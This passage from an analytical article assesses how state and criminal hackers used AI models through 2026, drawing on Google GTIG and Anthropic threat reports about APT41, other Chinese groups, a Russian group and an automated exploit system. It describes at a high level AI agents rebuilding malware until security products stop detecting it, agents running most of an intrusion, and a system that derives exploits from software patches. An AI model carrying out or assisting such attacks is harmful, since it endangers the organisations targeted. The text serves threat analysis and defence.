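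The productivity category is broad, however. GTIG also applied it to a suspected Chinese hacker who used Gemini to attack cloud systems and other technology that the hacker did not know well. This person may not have been able to carry out the attack without Gemini. GTIG seems to judge novelty by what hackers in general can do, so a large gain for one hacker can still count as productivity. The distinction probably matters less for APT41, unless OSSTUN required skills that its developers lacked.

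### How much is faster programming worth?

Gemini's help was probably modest. APT41 was already producing malware in large quantities, so it hardly lacked programmers. Programming is also only part of an intrusion. The hackers still have to get into a network, avoid notice and find something worth taking, and a better command-and-control framework helps with only some of this.

GTIG's next report, from February 2026, supports this view. GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen state groups "achieving breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". The report covered the last quarter of 2025, when GTIG again saw Gemini activity that was probably APT41's. GTIG's assessment suggests that the new malware had made little difference so far. That is consistent with the November headline, because malware can be novel without being a breakthrough.

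The opposing argument is that speed gives attackers an advantage. Once defenders can recognise a piece of malware, its makers have to alter or replace it, and if a chatbot cuts that work from a month to a day, defenders lose most of the time they had gained. APT41 was already quick at this, so a chatbot might save it more time on a large project like a framework than on an urgent repair.

Working faster can also make new kinds of work practical. In May 2026 GTIG described the North Korean group APT45 sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test exploits for them. A person could do each of these tasks, but GTIG thought the resulting collection of exploits would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance", which is close to describing a new capability.

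The strongest evidence that speed matters comes from a Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the group GTG-20006 and linked it to the one publicly known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI agents, which are models set up to carry out a series of steps with little supervision, to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer caught it.

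APT41 had asked Gemini about the same two jobs, writing attack software and obfuscating code, about a year earlier. The Russian group no longer needed a person to ask each question. Anthropic concluded that AI had, "at least in theory", shifted the burden back onto defenders, because new ways of detecting malware would no longer delay the attackers for long. It did not report how often the rebuilt malware got past defenders. But the group was clearly effective: it copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. The Russian group's work shows where help with programming can lead, although there is no public evidence that APT41 has built anything similar.

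### A Chinese group had already gone further

In mid-September 2025, weeks after APT41's requests, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-backed group using Claude to carry out intrusions, and it made the case public that November. According to MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, the hackers tried to break into about 30 companies around the world and succeeded with a few. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at four to six critical decision points in each attack.

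The percentage is hard to interpret because it depends on what counts as work. An agent might run thousands of routine scans while a person spends a minute deciding which company to attack, and that decision may matter more. The low success rate is also not very informative unless we know how often the same hackers succeed unaided.

APT41's requests are a poor guide to what state hackers could do with AI in 2025. APT41 was asking a chatbot for programming help at about the same time that another Chinese group, in the campaign Anthropic reported, was handing most of an attack over to AI. Anthropic did not name that group, and no public evidence connects it to APT41. APT41 may also have been doing more elsewhere, since Google's account covers only its use of Gemini.

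### What other state groups did in 2026

Google's later reports describe several Chinese groups trying to automate attacks. The table draws on GTIG's own text and three press accounts. CyberInsider and Mitchell cover the September report, and Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, covers the November one.

| Reported | Group | Use of AI | How far it got | Source |
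|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | APT31 | Had Gemini analyse attack techniques and test results for specific US targets, in one case while trying out the agent tool Hexstrike | No break-in reported | GTIG |
| May | Suspected Chinese group | Ran agents that look for weaknesses and check them | Used against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform | GTIG |
| September | China-linked espionage group | Tried to design, with Gemini's help, an agent that would examine a target and choose its next step | Attempts to build it | CyberInsider |
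| September | Another China-linked group | Asked several models for exploit scripts, phishing messages and debugging, to build an automated attack system | Experimental | Mitchell |
| November | China-linked group | Building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage | Unfinished | Otto |

The May case is the clearest example of a Chinese group using agents against real organisations, though GTIG did not say whether the agents gained access. Most of the other entries concern plans or unfinished software. The last two entries may describe the same group at different times.

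Meanwhile, state groups kept using AI much as APT41 had. In May, GTIG reported that the Chinese group APT27 had used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably managed a network of relay devices for hiding the source of its attacks. Townsend described a Chinese group, Basin Castle, that used language models to write obfuscated malware and fix commands it was running inside victims' networks. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) described a China-aligned group, Earth Krahang, that used AI to improve a publicly available exploit for a WordPress plugin so it could scan for victims on a large scale.

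A group that wants to automate its attacks has to write the software to do it, and at least one of the groups in the table asked Gemini for help with that. Agents therefore did not fully replace chatbots as programming assistants.

### Criminals and unidentified hackers

In May 2026, Google's GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. The attackers were criminals rather than state hackers. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not fixed. The criminals planned to use the flaw on a large scale to get past two-factor login on a popular administration tool, although they would still have needed valid passwords. GTIG inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score, but it did not think the model was Gemini.

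In September GTIG described criminals who used AI agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours. CyberInsider reported that GTIG considered the techniques familiar and thought the campaign mattered because of the agents' speed and independence. GTIG had not yet seen attackers use AI to find and exploit zero-day flaws in real targets without human direction.

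Two months later, GTIG announced what it believed was the first intrusion that AI ran from start to finish. Otto explained that the system, which GTIG calls exploit_agent, compares the code of widely used software before and after a fix. It works out the flaw from the changes, then writes and launches an exploit. This can work because many users are slow to install fixes. It differs from finding zero-day flaws because the software's maker has already found and fixed the flaw.

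The operators wrote comments in Russian and seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. GTIG did not name a group or state, so the case shows what attackers can now automate but is not evidence that a state group has done so.

According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), GTIG found that these automated systems "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces that make them easier to catch. This is a smaller problem for a criminal who wants passwords from thousands of websites than for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year. A group like APT41 might therefore still prefer a private C2 framework run by people, even if a chatbot helped to write it. The framework's advantage in stealth may not last, since GTIG expects the automated systems to become harder to detect.

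Attacks on zero-day flaws have also risen. GTIG counted 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025, according to Markovic. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count does not show how many of the attacks involved AI.

### What AI companies can see

Most of this evidence comes from the companies that run the models, and each sees mainly its own users. In February 2026, after mentioning a tool that advertised autonomous agents, GTIG wrote that it had not yet seen "these capabilities" in real attacks. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a campaign run mostly by agents. Both accounts can be accurate, because the hackers in that campaign used Claude and would not have appeared in Gemini's records.

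Google sees more than a company that only runs a model, because Mandiant investigates break-ins for their victims. GTIG learned of exploit_agent from a server that its operators had left exposed, and it could study PROMPTSTEAL by examining the malware, even though PROMPTSTEAL never contacts Gemini. But this kind of investigation works best when the AI takes part in the attack. If hackers only ask a chatbot for help with their code, the finished program may contain no sign of that help.

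The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable and novel it had found. Publishing such cases is a sensible way to warn defenders, but it makes the reports a poor basis for estimating what most state hackers do. Increasingly dramatic cases could reflect changes in what hackers do, in what investigators can detect, or in what companies consider worth publishing. APT41's requests are useful partly because they are so ordinary, though GTIG chose to publish them too.

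Google sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in making the threat look serious. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which announced the November 2026 findings, also promoted its security product, Google AI Threat Defense. Google also has an interest in making Gemini look safe, which a report of only "productivity gains" would support. Neither interest makes the findings false, but both are good reasons to give more weight to cases where outsiders can examine the malware, which they cannot do with OSSTUN.

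The largest gap in what investigators can see is hackers' use of open-weight models. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that GTIG suspected the Chinese group UNC6508 of running one inside a victim's cloud system. Investigators have a chance of finding a model there, but they would have almost none if a group ran it on its own computers.

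In January 2025, GTIG could count the state groups it had seen using Gemini. In September 2026, its chief analyst, John Hultquist, told The Hacker News that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". He is probably right, but no AI company can count them.
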